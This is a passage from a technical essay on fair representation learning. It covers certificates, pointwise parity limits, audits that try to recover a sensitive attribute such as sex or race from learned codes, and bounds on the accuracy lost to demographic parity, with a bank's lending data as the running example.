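where p_y is the share of positive labels in the cell and p_s is the share of one group. The second term discourages splits that separate the sexes, and γ sets its weight. The procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, but the choice matters. When Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with a standard clustering method that ignored fairness, both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse.

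On the Heritage Health dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, one FARE encoder allowed 79.3 percent accuracy. A small neural network trained on its codes had a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate's upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first network, so testing only that network would have understated the risk, but all stayed below 39.1 points.

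The certificate can be far above the measured gap. When Jovanović and colleagues used codes from Heritage Health to predict five medical conditions that the encoder had not been trained on, they looked for the most accurate result with a measured gap of at most 5 points. The certificate was 12 points for three conditions, but 43 and 57 for the other two. The difference comes partly from the sample size and partly from the certificate covering every possible use of the codes.

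Restricting the encoder also reduces accuracy somewhat. In the main experiments, which included US census data on incomes, the best FARE result was up to 1.5 points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original records. Training took seconds, compared with minutes or hours for the other methods.

FARE is separate from the VIB, but a bank could combine them by dividing the space of VIB codes into a few dozen regions and releasing only the region containing each borrower's code. The same intervals would then apply. Gitiaux and Rangwala's binary codes already have a finite number of possible values, but a 10-digit code has 1,024, and many of those would be shared by too few borrowers to give a useful interval.

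### Limits on every code

Because leakage is an average, it can also be small when a rare code reveals a person's sex. Suppose half the borrowers are women, and everyone gets the same code except 2 percent of the women, who all get a second code. The leakage is about 0.01 bits, and the largest possible gap between men's and women's approval rates is 2 percentage points. But everyone with the second code is a woman, and a firm could refuse all of them.

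Allowing no leakage would prevent this, but it can make the codes useless. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, give conditions under which a code that leaks nothing must also carry no information about the record. In the simplest case, the record has two possible values and the share of men differs between them, so any code that reveals something about the record also reveals something about sex. They therefore allow a small average leakage and look for the code that carries the most information about the label, subject to that limit and a limit on I(Z;X).

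Later in the same year, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, replaced the average with a condition on every value z of the code:

Σₛ [P(s|z) − P(s)]² / P(s) ≤ ε².

For two groups of equal size and ε = 0.1, the share of men must be between 45 and 55 percent at every code, so the special value is impossible. The condition also limits the parity gap to ε/(2√[π(1−π)]), where π is one group's share of the population. This limit is ε for groups of equal size and 2.3ε when one group is 5 percent of the population.

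Zamani and colleagues give two reasons for the change. One is that parity itself compares probabilities outcome by outcome. Some earlier work therefore required |P(z|S=1) − P(z|S=0)| to be small for every z, but small differences can add up when there are many codes. With 100 codes, half of them could have probability 0.015 for men and 0.005 for women, and the other half the reverse. No difference exceeds 0.01, but approving only people with codes in the first half produces a gap of 50 points between men's and women's approval rates. The condition above prevents this because it compares each difference with how common the code is.

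The other reason is that small leakage simplifies the mathematics. If every code leaves the probabilities of the groups almost unchanged, simple quadratic formulas approximate the information terms. A standard matrix calculation then gives the best code, with no network to train. This works only for small ε, and it assumes that the designer knows the joint distribution of the records, the labels and the attribute. The main results also assume that there are exactly as many possible records as groups, which is far from a lender's situation.

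Their numerical example has two possible records, two groups and two labels. At ε = 0.01, which guarantees a gap of at most 1.1 points, the best code keeps only about 5 percent of the record's information about the label. The conditions for the approximation hold up to ε ≈ 0.0125, but the example extends to ε = 0.05. At that value, the formula gives 0.0128 nats of label information, more than the 0.0095 nats the record contains.

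A bank with real data would also have to check the condition from a sample. It can do this with FARE's intervals when there are finitely many codes. In the three-cell example, women are 60 percent of cell C, which corresponds to ε = 0.2. The interval for that cell extends to about 66 percent, so the bank could certify only ε ≈ 0.31.

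## Testing whether the information is really gone

Few methods come with a certificate like FARE's, so researchers usually test their representations by trying to recover the sensitive information from them. A bank would run this test in four steps.

1. It freezes the encoder and computes codes for borrowers whose sex it knows.
2. It trains a classifier, the attacker, to predict sex from most of these codes.
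3. It measures the attacker's accuracy on the remaining borrowers.
4. It compares the result with the accuracy of guessing without the codes.

If the attacker predicts sex clearly better than guessing, the codes leak information about it. If not, either the codes hold no such information or this attacker failed to find it. An attacker's success, like an adversary's during training, gives only a lower bound on leakage. Gupta and colleagues warn that the test can therefore pass unfair codes as fair.

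### Measuring an attack

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of leakage when one group is larger than the other. In an earlier example, 5 percent of borrowers belonged to a minority, and the code was 1 for 74.7 percent of the minority and 48.7 percent of everyone else. Even among borrowers with a 1, only 7.5 percent belong to the minority, so the most accurate attacker guesses "majority" every time and is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the codes. By this measure the codes seem to leak nothing, but a firm could still use them to create a 26-point gap in approval rates.

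Balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy within each group, avoids this problem. An attacker with no information scores 50 percent. In the example, an attacker that predicts "minority" whenever the code is 1 is right for 74.7 percent of the minority and 51.3 percent of the majority, so its balanced accuracy is 63 percent. If a firm approved exactly the people the attacker puts in one group, the gap in approval rates would be twice the attacker's excess over 50 percent, here 26 points. The bank also has to give the two groups equal weight when it trains the attacker, or the attacker will still predict the larger group too often.

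*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and balanced accuracy. Its method adapts a pretrained image network to classify photographs of faces, using a representation with two parts. The task part is used to predict the label. The sensitive part is trained to predict the sensitive attribute, and the method then adds random noise to that part. In one test on CelebA, the sensitive attribute was age, and about 77 percent of people were in the larger age group. An attacker predicted age from the task part with 74.6 percent accuracy, which is worse than always guessing the larger group. But its balanced accuracy was 60.4 percent, enough for a classifier's rate of positive predictions to differ by about 21 points between the two age groups.

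The same experiments show that an attacker can miss information that is certainly there. With gender as the attribute, an attacker given only the task part had 68.3 percent accuracy. An attacker given both the task part and the noisy part had 52.1 percent, although it could have matched the first by ignoring the noisy part. Attackers with 3 and 10 hidden layers reached only 52.2 and 52.4 percent. Noise in one part of a code cannot remove information from the other, so the noisy inputs probably just made the attackers harder to train. Tang and colleagues instead take the low figures as evidence that the noise suppresses the attribute.

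### Changing the attacker

The choice of attacker can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the earlier comparison on Adult by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, a random forest recovered sex from the Variational Fair Autoencoder's codes with up to 95 percent accuracy. Its accuracy on their own private representation was at most 64 percent, below the 67 percent from always guessing "man".

An attacker's raw accuracy can fall below the baseline even when the representation still contains sensitive information. An attacker that guesses "man" for a random 80 percent of people is right 60 percent of the time and has learned nothing. Another that correctly classifies 70 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women has a similar accuracy, 62 percent, but its balanced accuracy is 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for the first.

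Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also used the neural estimator MINE to measure the leakage, and got 0.01 to 0.08 for the private representation and 0.28 to 0.44 for the Variational Fair Autoencoder. If these figures are in bits, like the COMPAS figures, the second range is too low, because by Fano's inequality an attacker can reach 95 percent accuracy only if the leakage is at least 0.62 bits.

COMPAS gives a cleaner comparison because the two groups are almost the same size, so guessing is right 51 percent of the time. The table shows the range of the attackers' accuracy, in percent, across each method's settings. The privacy-preserving variational autoencoder is a similar method whose encoder also receives the sensitive attribute.

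| Method | Linear attacker | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Private representation | 54–60 | 52–56 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 45–59 | 96–100 |
| Privacy-preserving variational autoencoder | 46–62 | 96–99 |

An auditor who used only the linear attacker would have judged the three methods about equally safe, with the private representation slightly less safe than the other two. The random forest recovers race almost perfectly from those two, but it does less well than the linear attacker on the private representation. Since the more flexible attacker is not always the stronger one, an audit should try several attackers and report the most successful result.

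Sometimes the attacker does not need to change. Gupta and colleagues examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported almost complete removal of information about sex from the Adult data with little loss of accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, while Adversarial Forgetting learns a mask that blocks parts of the code. They trained new attackers with the same design as the original adversary, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and these could not predict sex from the raw codes at all.

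After standard scaling, which subtracts the average from each dimension of the code and divides by its standard deviation, the same kind of attacker could easily predict sex. This scaling is routine before training a classifier, so a lending firm could expose the attribute without meaning to. Adding batch normalisation, a similar rescaling, to the adversary during training made little difference. Some of these codes led to larger parity gaps than the original records did with no fairness constraint.

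A firm's choice of classifier matters too. On the earlier score for the trade-off between accuracy and parity, LAFTR, another adversarial method in the comparison, reached 0.264 on Adult with a support vector machine as the downstream classifier, 0.155 with a small neural network and 0.089 with a random forest. The scores for Gupta and colleagues' own method, FCRL, varied less, at 0.327, 0.307 and 0.303 with the same three classifiers.

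### The largest audit

Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning (AutoML) to choose the attacker, instead of leaving the choice to the auditor. AutoML software tries many kinds of classifier, settings and preprocessing steps and keeps the best combination. They tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Portuguese bank marketing records, and census records from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because AutoML predicted race from the other columns in those records much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

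For each method and dataset, they split the data 15 times into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. On each split, they tried 100 settings of the method with three-fold cross-validation and kept the one that best predicted the label. They then retrained the method at 11 values of a weight γ, from 0, where only the label counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. This produced 7,920 sets of codes and took 225,000 model fits, most of them in the search for good settings. The attacks took another 110,000 fits, about 14 for each set of codes.

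Judged only by the fairness and accuracy of their decisions, the methods were roughly equal. The attacks separated them clearly.

| Method | Means of removing the attribute | Type of code | AutoML attack at high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on leakage, computed from binary units | Random, binary | Close to guessing |
| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty, without the randomness | Deterministic, quantized | Close to guessing |
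| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Informed decoder and MMD penalty | Random, continuous | Close to guessing |
| ICVAE (Moyer and colleagues' method) | Informed decoder and leakage penalty | Random, continuous | Close to guessing |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Deterministic, continuous | Well above guessing |
| NVP | Moves the attribute into one variable and sets it to zero | Deterministic, continuous | Well above guessing |
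| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Deterministic, continuous | Well above guessing |
| Prototypes | Equal average probabilities | Deterministic, continuous | Well above guessing |

In the table, BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI both resisted the attacks. They differ mainly in whether the binary units are random, so a code does not need noise to resist the attacks if its values are coarse enough. The Variational Fair Autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both use the MMD penalty, but only the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which has noisy codes, resisted the attacks. The result for prototypes depends partly on the implementation, because Zemel and colleagues described a random assignment to prototypes, whereas the version that Cerrato and colleagues used returns the same continuous numbers every time for a given input.

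DebiasClassifier shows why it is risky to judge codes by the decisions made from them. On COMPAS it had the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions of all eight methods, but AutoML could still recover race from its codes. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can hide such leakage. If race and rearrest are correlated, a classifier that predicts rearrest badly will treat the groups roughly equally, even when the codes would allow a better classifier to discriminate.

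Despite the good results for noisy codes, noise only makes removal possible, and the training objective still has to achieve it. The Variational Fair Autoencoder leaked heavily in Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' tests, and Moyer and colleagues' attackers recovered sex from it. In the AutoML audit, it resisted attack only at high γ, where the label has little weight. At γ = 1 the label has no weight, so a failed attack may mean only that the code is nearly empty.

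### Why deterministic codes keep the attribute

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the pattern. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, different records always get different codes. Anyone who knew the network could work back from the code to the record, so I(Z;S) = I(X;S) and the network has removed no information about S.

Take again the record with two fair binary digits, one for a degree and one for sex. An encoder trained to hide sex might compute

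z = degree + 0.0001 × sex.

The four possible codes are 0, 0.0001, 1 and 1.0001. They still identify sex exactly, but only through differences of 0.0001. A neural network would need weights in the tens of thousands to respond to such small differences, and an adversary of ordinary size is unlikely to learn those weights in a few training steps. The encoder can therefore pass the adversarial test by shrinking the information about sex without removing it.

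Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the code limits the best possible attacker to 50.02 percent accuracy in guessing sex, because the noise is a thousand times larger than the difference between men and women. The noisy code still identifies the degree with less than one error in a million. Rescaling the noisy code does not help the attacker, because it magnifies the noise and the difference by the same factor. Rounding the original code to two decimal places instead would remove the information about sex completely and keep the degree.

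The same mechanism would explain the effect of standard scaling in Gupta and colleagues' tests. If the encoder stores 0.0001 × sex in a separate dimension, scaling turns that dimension into −1 for one sex and +1 for the other.

The theorem is somewhat too strong. Cerrato and colleagues say that different records get different codes even when the code has fewer dimensions than the record. This is usually true when the number of possible records is finite, because almost any choice of weights gives them different codes. It fails for continuous columns. If the degree digit in the example were an exact income that could take any value, a code of income + 0.0001 × sex would reveal almost nothing about sex, because a tiny difference in income would change the code just as much. Deterministic networks can therefore lose information, and the attacks are better evidence than the theorem that the tested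 methods did not remove enough of it.

Cerrato and colleagues list further exceptions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very small differences eventually disappear. A ReLU unit, which outputs zero for every negative input, can give different records the same code. But for records with discrete columns, the leakage from such a network changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent has no useful gradient. A version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU units did not consistently remove the attribute either.

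### Releasing the mean

A VIB adds noise during training, but its user can easily lose the protection afterwards. The rate limits only the information in a random draw from the encoder. If the bank releases the encoder's means instead, the code is deterministic again and that limit no longer applies.

Suppose the encoder gives every man a mean of 0.1 and every woman a mean of −0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The rate is 0.007 bits, so a random draw reveals almost nothing about sex, and the best attacker guesses it correctly 54 percent of the time if the groups are equal in size. An attacker who sees the means instead is right every time. Kim and colleagues showed this kind of leak in an experiment where a network recovered hidden digits once the noise was removed.

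*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that using the mean is common practice with variational autoencoders. It also measured total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions of a code are independent. As the training penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of random draws generally fell, but that of the means generally rose. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) traces the difference to dimensions whose means are highly correlated. For example, if two dimensions both have means of 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women, the means have a correlation of 1, while random draws have a correlation of about 0.01. Noise hides a pattern that remains in the means, as it does with leakage, although total correlation does not measure leakage.

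An attacker who sees several draws for the same person can estimate the mean by averaging them. Tang and colleagues tested this with gender as the attribute. The attacker's accuracy was 52.1 percent with a single draw of the noisy part, 63.6 percent with the average of 5 draws and 92.5 percent with the average of 50. Averaging 50 draws makes the noise about seven times smaller, which would raise the best attacker's accuracy from 54 to 76 percent in the example with means of 0.1 and −0.1.

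The bank should therefore draw one code for each borrower, store it and give the same code to every firm. If it drew a new code for each request, firms could pool their copies. The bank must also keep the random numbers secret, because anyone who knows them and the scale of the noise can subtract the noise.

With random codes, two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions. Quantized codes avoid this, and DetBinaryMI's results suggest that they can also resist attacks, but rounding has to be part of training. If the bank released only the sign of each mean in the example, it would reveal everyone's sex.

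### Audits since 2025 and the replies

Recent audits have repeatedly found that the result depends on the attacker. In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) attacked codes for the Adult dataset in two rounds, first with the type of attacker each method was designed to resist, then with much deeper and wider networks. For three earlier methods, the attackers' accuracy in predicting sex rose from 67–72 percent in the first round to 75–85 percent in the second. Guessing would give 50 percent.

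Sinigaglia and colleagues propose two methods that need no adversary. One pushes the codes of each group separately towards the same standard normal distribution. The other matches only the averages and variances. They accept that this second method may leave the attribute in the code, as long as a logistic regression cannot use it. The large networks reached balanced accuracies of 56.6 and 57.5 percent on these two sets of codes, which by the formula still allow a parity gap of 13 to 15 points.

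Some audits still rely on linear attackers. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses adversarial training to remove attributes from the codes of a tabular data model. It measures success by AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Adversarial training reduced the AUC from 0.746 to 0.542. But the attackers were linear, so we can't infer much from these figures about what a random forest might find.

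*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that a linear attacker fails whenever the two groups have the same average code, however much the codes differ otherwise. Equal averages therefore guarantee protection only against linear attackers, and only on the data used to compute the averages. *FairSplit* (2026) tests linear and nonlinear attackers on a method that divides each code into a "fair" and a "sensitive" part. When the codes came from a frozen CLIP model, linear attackers had a balanced accuracy of 50 to 64 percent on the fair part. A nonlinear network recovered the sensitive attribute from the fair part in every setting, and the study concludes that its method reduces the fair part's dependence on the attribute but does not remove it.

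Defenders of these methods have three main replies. The first is to build methods that resist nonlinear attackers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove the attribute from finished codes and track how much useful information is lost. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods, especially on codes from more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) returns to the informed decoder and proves that reconstruction combined with independence protects against nonlinear attackers. But real training achieves independence only approximately, so the bank would still have to test the codes.

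Another reply is that the audit gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that training an attacker requires the codes, the sensitive attribute for some of the same people, and a way to match those people to their codes. This is a fair point about privacy, and a reason for the bank to keep names and account numbers separate from the codes. It is less reassuring about discrimination, because a lending model trained only to predict repayment can pick up information about sex whenever that information improves its predictions, even if nobody at the bank knows any borrower's sex.

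Leakage does not prove that a particular classifier uses the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trained networks on CelebA with different numbers of examples that broke the usual link between the label and the attribute. A linear attacker's AUC for predicting the attribute stayed between 0.97 and 0.99, yet the network trained on balanced data was much more accurate for the group that the others served worst. A company that runs its own classifier could therefore reasonably test that classifier's decisions directly, but a bank that releases codes to outside firms cannot do this because it does not know what their classifiers will use.

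## The accuracy lost when groups have different base rates

Suppose the bank's codes contain no information about sex. Any firm that uses only the codes then approves men and women at equal rates. If men and women repay at different rates, some of these decisions must be wrong, however good the firm's model is. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on these errors.

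### A lower bound on error

Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates of men and women, r₁ and r₀ their approval rates, and e₁ and e₀ the shares of wrong decisions in each group. The proof takes three steps.

1. If a firm made no mistakes in a group, its approval rate would equal the group's base rate. Each mistake moves the number of approvals by one, so |p₁ − r₁| ≤ e₁ and |p₀ − r₀| ≤ e₀.
2. By the triangle inequality, |p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₀| + |r₀ − p₀|.
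3. Combining the two gives e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − |r₁ − r₀|.

The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity gap. Under exact parity, at least one group's error rate is half the difference in base rates or more.

In the running example, 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women repay. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 50 points, an average of 25 percent. The rank code reaches this minimum. A firm that uses it approves everyone marked "repaid", refuses everyone marked "defaulted", and must choose what to do with the "unclear" half of each group, where all the men would repay and all the women would default.

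| Treatment of "unclear" borrowers | Approval rate in each group | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuse all | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Approve a random half | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The average error is 25 percent in every row, but under the first two policies all the errors fall on one group. The theorem limits only the sum of the two groups' error rates, so a firm can satisfy parity and make no errors about men while getting half its decisions about women wrong.

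Compression also loses more accuracy here than the bound requires. The codes that record repayment for some borrowers and are blank for the rest have an average error of 50 percentage points minus the parity gap, exactly twice the minimum. With a gap of 5 points, their average error is 45 percent. A code that records repayment for a random tenth of borrowers and the rank code's value for everyone else has the same gap but an error of only 22.5 percent.

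### The bound for representations

Zhao and Gordon also state the bound in terms of the codes themselves, so that it covers every classifier:

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − D,

where D is the total variation distance between men's and women's codes, which is the largest possible parity gap. A guarantee of low leakage therefore implies a minimum error. With groups of equal size, a leakage of 0.01 bits limits D to 11.8 points, so the error rates in the running example must add up to at least 38.2 points.

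Two further versions replace total variation with other distances. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two groups' distributions from their midpoint. For groups of equal size this is simply the leakage, so the bound becomes

e₁ + e₀ ≥ ½ [√I(Y;S) − √I(Z;S)]²,

with information in bits and I(Z;S) no larger than I(Y;S). The other uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Both are much weaker when leakage is zero. In the running example they require the errors to add up to only 9.4 and 6.7 points, compared with 50 for total variation.

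With more than two groups, parity requires all the approval rates to be equal. In the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compute the resulting bound with a linear program. They also show that the two-group bound is tight by constructing a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the smallest possible error, assuming the best unconstrained classifier for each group is known.

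### What parity costs on Adult

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women are high earners. The difference is 19.7 points, so under parity at least one group has an error rate of 9.85 percent or more. The minimum overall error rate is lower because women are only 32.7 percent of the dataset. A classifier that made all its errors on women could be wrong about only 0.327 × 19.7 = 6.4 percent of people. Maximizing overall accuracy therefore favors classifiers that concentrate errors in the smaller group.

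Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult dataset with an adversary that tried to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. The table shows their results in percent or percentage points, along with the minimum sum of errors that each parity gap implies.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
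| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Reducing the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points raised the overall error by less than one point, although the theoretical minimum rose by almost 16. This was possible because the theorem only sets a minimum for total error, and the network already made many mistakes without the adversary. Parity affected which people were misclassified more than it affected the number of mistakes. The theorem does not explain the loss in the last row, where the error rose by 3.5 points with almost no improvement in parity.

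To find the extra accuracy lost to parity, we need to know how predictable the labels are. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error at each parity gap from each person's group and their probability of a positive label. The best classifier that is allowed to use sex applies a different threshold to each group. For instance, if the groups are the same size and men need a 60 percent chance of repaying to get a loan, women need a 40 percent chance.

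These thresholds change the decisions that add the least error. Refusing a borrower with a 55 percent chance of repaying raises the chance of a mistake from 45 to 55 percent, whereas refusing one with a 95 percent chance raises it from 5 to 95 percent. Parity therefore adds little error when many people are close to the threshold. In the running example, the lender can tell from the record who will repay, so nobody is close to the threshold and each changed decision adds one error. On the Adult dataset, Sharma and colleagues estimated the probabilities with logistic regression, and every fairness method they tested had a higher error than their estimate at the same level of unfairness.

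Releasing a code need not reduce accuracy beyond the loss that parity already requires. The bank could release only the decision of the best classifier that satisfies parity. That decision is independent of sex, so it is a code with no leakage, and a firm that copies it loses no further accuracy. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, construct representations with this property when the encoder is allowed to use the group. However, a single decision serves only one label.

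Agarwal and Deshpande also show that the best code may have to be random. In their example, half the people belong to an advantaged group, have identical records, and have a positive label 75 percent of the time. The other group has two equally common kinds of record. The first kind has a positive label half the time, and the second never does. Without randomness, a rule that satisfies parity must approve everyone or nobody, and either choice is wrong 50 percent of the time. Approving a random half of the advantaged group and everyone with the first kind of record in the other group cuts the error to 37.5 percent.

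### Whether the loss is real

All these figures measure accuracy against the recorded labels. Suppose the records in the running example are biased, and half of each group would actually repay. Then one-third of the men recorded as repaying defaulted, and one-third of the women recorded as defaulting repaid. A classifier that predicts every true outcome correctly would satisfy parity but have a measured error of 25 percent in each group. A classifier that copies the records would have a measured error of zero, even though it would be wrong about a quarter of borrowers.

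*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that the trade-off is tautological when labels are biased, because accuracy measured on those labels includes past unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) also calls it a false trade-off. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions on which the same classifier is optimal for both fairness and accuracy, even if it shows a trade-off on the given data. However, such a distribution may not describe the actual borrowers.

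Testing this requires data with both biased and more reliable labels, and such data is rare. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used records of 856 school pupils. The biased labels were people's guesses about how the pupils would do, and the more reliable labels were the pupils' actual results. Models trained on the guesses showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they were tested against the guesses, but the two tended to improve together when the models were tested against the actual results. This supports the argument in cases where labels are human judgements, although the dataset is small and the actual results may still reflect some bias.

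The argument is weaker for loans because repayment is an event, not somebody's opinion. The bank's records may still be misleading because they lack outcomes for the people it refused. But if women in the population repay less often, perhaps because employers pay them less, approving them at the same rate as men means lending to some women who will default or refusing some men who would have repaid. Past injustice may be a good reason to accept these errors.

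Biased labels can also distort measures of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In one test, with networks that outline regions in photographs, raising label corruption from 50 to 75 percent reduced the gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against clean ones. This problem affects equalized odds and comparisons of error rates, but not demographic parity, which does not use labels.

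The theorem implies no loss of accuracy when base rates are equal, as they are in the balanced test sets of the earlier image experiments. It also does not apply to every fairness criterion. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier has equal error rates in both groups even when base rates differ. Such a classifier also satisfies equalized odds.

Asking for parity and equalized odds together is more costly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group is at most

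(parity gap + equalized odds gap) / |p₁ − p₀|.

The rank code reaches this limit if the firm approves a random half of the "unclear" borrowers. Its parity gap is then zero, its equalized odds gap is one-third, and the difference between true and false positive rates is two-thirds in each group. Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most results were well below the limit, so existing methods lose more predictive value than these criteria require.

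### Codes with exactly zero leakage

An encoder that sees only the record cannot always produce a useful code without leakage. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, such a code exists unless the chance of repayment is a linear function of the probability that the borrower is a man:

P(Y=1|x) = a + b P(S=1|x) for every record x.

If a code leaks nothing about sex, the records assigned to each of its values must have the same overall share of men. If the chance of repayment is a linear function of the chance that a record belongs to a man, these groups also have the same repayment rate, so the code reveals nothing about repayment. If the relation is not linear, groups with the same share of men can have different repayment rates. Suppose three kinds of record are equally common, with a 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of belonging to a man and a 40, 90 and 60 percent chance of repayment. A code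 that only separates the second kind from the other two leaks nothing, because both groups are half men. But it helps predict repayment, because 90 percent of the second kind repay, compared with 50 percent of the others.

This also explains why a record with two possible values allowed no useful code in the earlier case from Zamani and colleagues, since two points always lie on a straight line. Real records have so many possible values that an exactly linear relation is unlikely.

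Zamani and colleagues also give an upper limit on the label information in a code with no leakage. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, their formula reduces to

I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y) − |p₁ − p₀| H(S).

In the running example the limit is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, which is the amount the rank code holds. On Adult it is about 0.62 bits, compared with 0.80 bits of uncertainty about income. The limit on Adult probably matters little in practice, because if no model can make fewer errors than Zhao and Gordon's network without the adversary, the records contain at most 0.49 bits about income, which is already below the limit.

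If the bank allows a leakage of ε bits and a rate of r bits, the limits become

I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|S) + ε and I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|X) + r.

Zamani and colleagues construct codes that reach the first limit when the label determines the attribute and the permitted rate is high enough. In their example, the label is a handwritten digit and the sensitive attribute is the group of digits it belongs to. The limits are much less precise when the label does not determine the attribute, as with repayment and sex in the running example. With ε = 0 in that example, the first limit is 0.811 bits and the corresponding construction guarantees zero, while the true maximum is 0.5 bits. Some of their other guarantees subtract about 3.5 bits from the label information, so they are useful only for labels with many possible values.

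Requiring zero leakage also raises the rate needed for a given amount of label information. In the running example, a code that records repayment for a random half of borrowers holds 0.5 bits about the label at a rate of 0.5 bits. The rank code, which leaks nothing, needs a rate of 0.811 bits to hold the same amount. No code without leakage can do this at a lower rate, because 0.5 bits is the most such a code can hold about the label, and reaching that maximum requires the code to determine repayment once sex is known.

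Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar call this lowest sufficient rate the critical rate in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026). If the rate limit is above the critical rate, it has no effect, and a linear program finds the best code. If the limit is below it, the code must lose label information to meet the limit, and the problem is no longer linear. For this case, they developed an algorithm that imposes zero leakage as a constraint, so the user does not have to search for a large enough penalty.

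Their test can be described in lending terms. Four kinds of record are equally common. The first two belong to one group and have a 40 and 20 percent chance of a positive label, while the last two belong to the other group and have a 30 and 10 percent chance. A code that reports only whether a record is the better or worse kind within its group leaks nothing. It keeps 0.039 of the record's 0.050 bits about the label, the maximum possible without leakage, and its rate of 1 bit is the critical rate. (The general condition that Zhong and colleagues print for a useful code is too strict, because this example fails it.)

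At lower rates, their algorithm kept leakage at zero, to within numerical precision, and retained only slightly less label information than the ordinary bottleneck. At most settings, the ordinary bottleneck leaked about as much information about the attribute as it kept about the label. The algorithm provably converges, but its solution is approximate and may not be the best code. It also needs the exact joint distribution of records, labels and groups, which a bank can only estimate. A code with zero leakage under the estimate may still leak information about real applicants' groups.

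## Fairness criteria that independence from the attribute does not deliver

A code that reveals nothing about sex guarantees demographic parity, but not equalized odds or calibration by group. Removing sex from a code can break both of those criteria. Each of the three criteria holds when a different information term is zero.

| Condition | Meaning | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z;S) = 0 | The code reveals nothing about sex | Demographic parity |
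| I(Z;S\|Y) = 0 | Among people with the same label, the code reveals nothing about sex | Equalized odds |
| I(Y;S\|Z) = 0 | Among people with the same code, sex reveals nothing about the label | Calibration by group |

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive the conditions for parity and equalized odds. The data processing inequality extends both guarantees to every decision rule a firm might build.

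The guarantee for calibration is narrower. If I(Y;S|Z) = 0, the repayment probability P(Y=1|Z) is a calibrated score, but a firm might not use it. If the firm ignored the code and approved everyone, approved men and women would repay at their different base rates. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues use this argument in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) to prove that, when base rates differ, no code can guarantee equal repayment rates among approved men and women under every decision rule.

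### Calibration before and after removal

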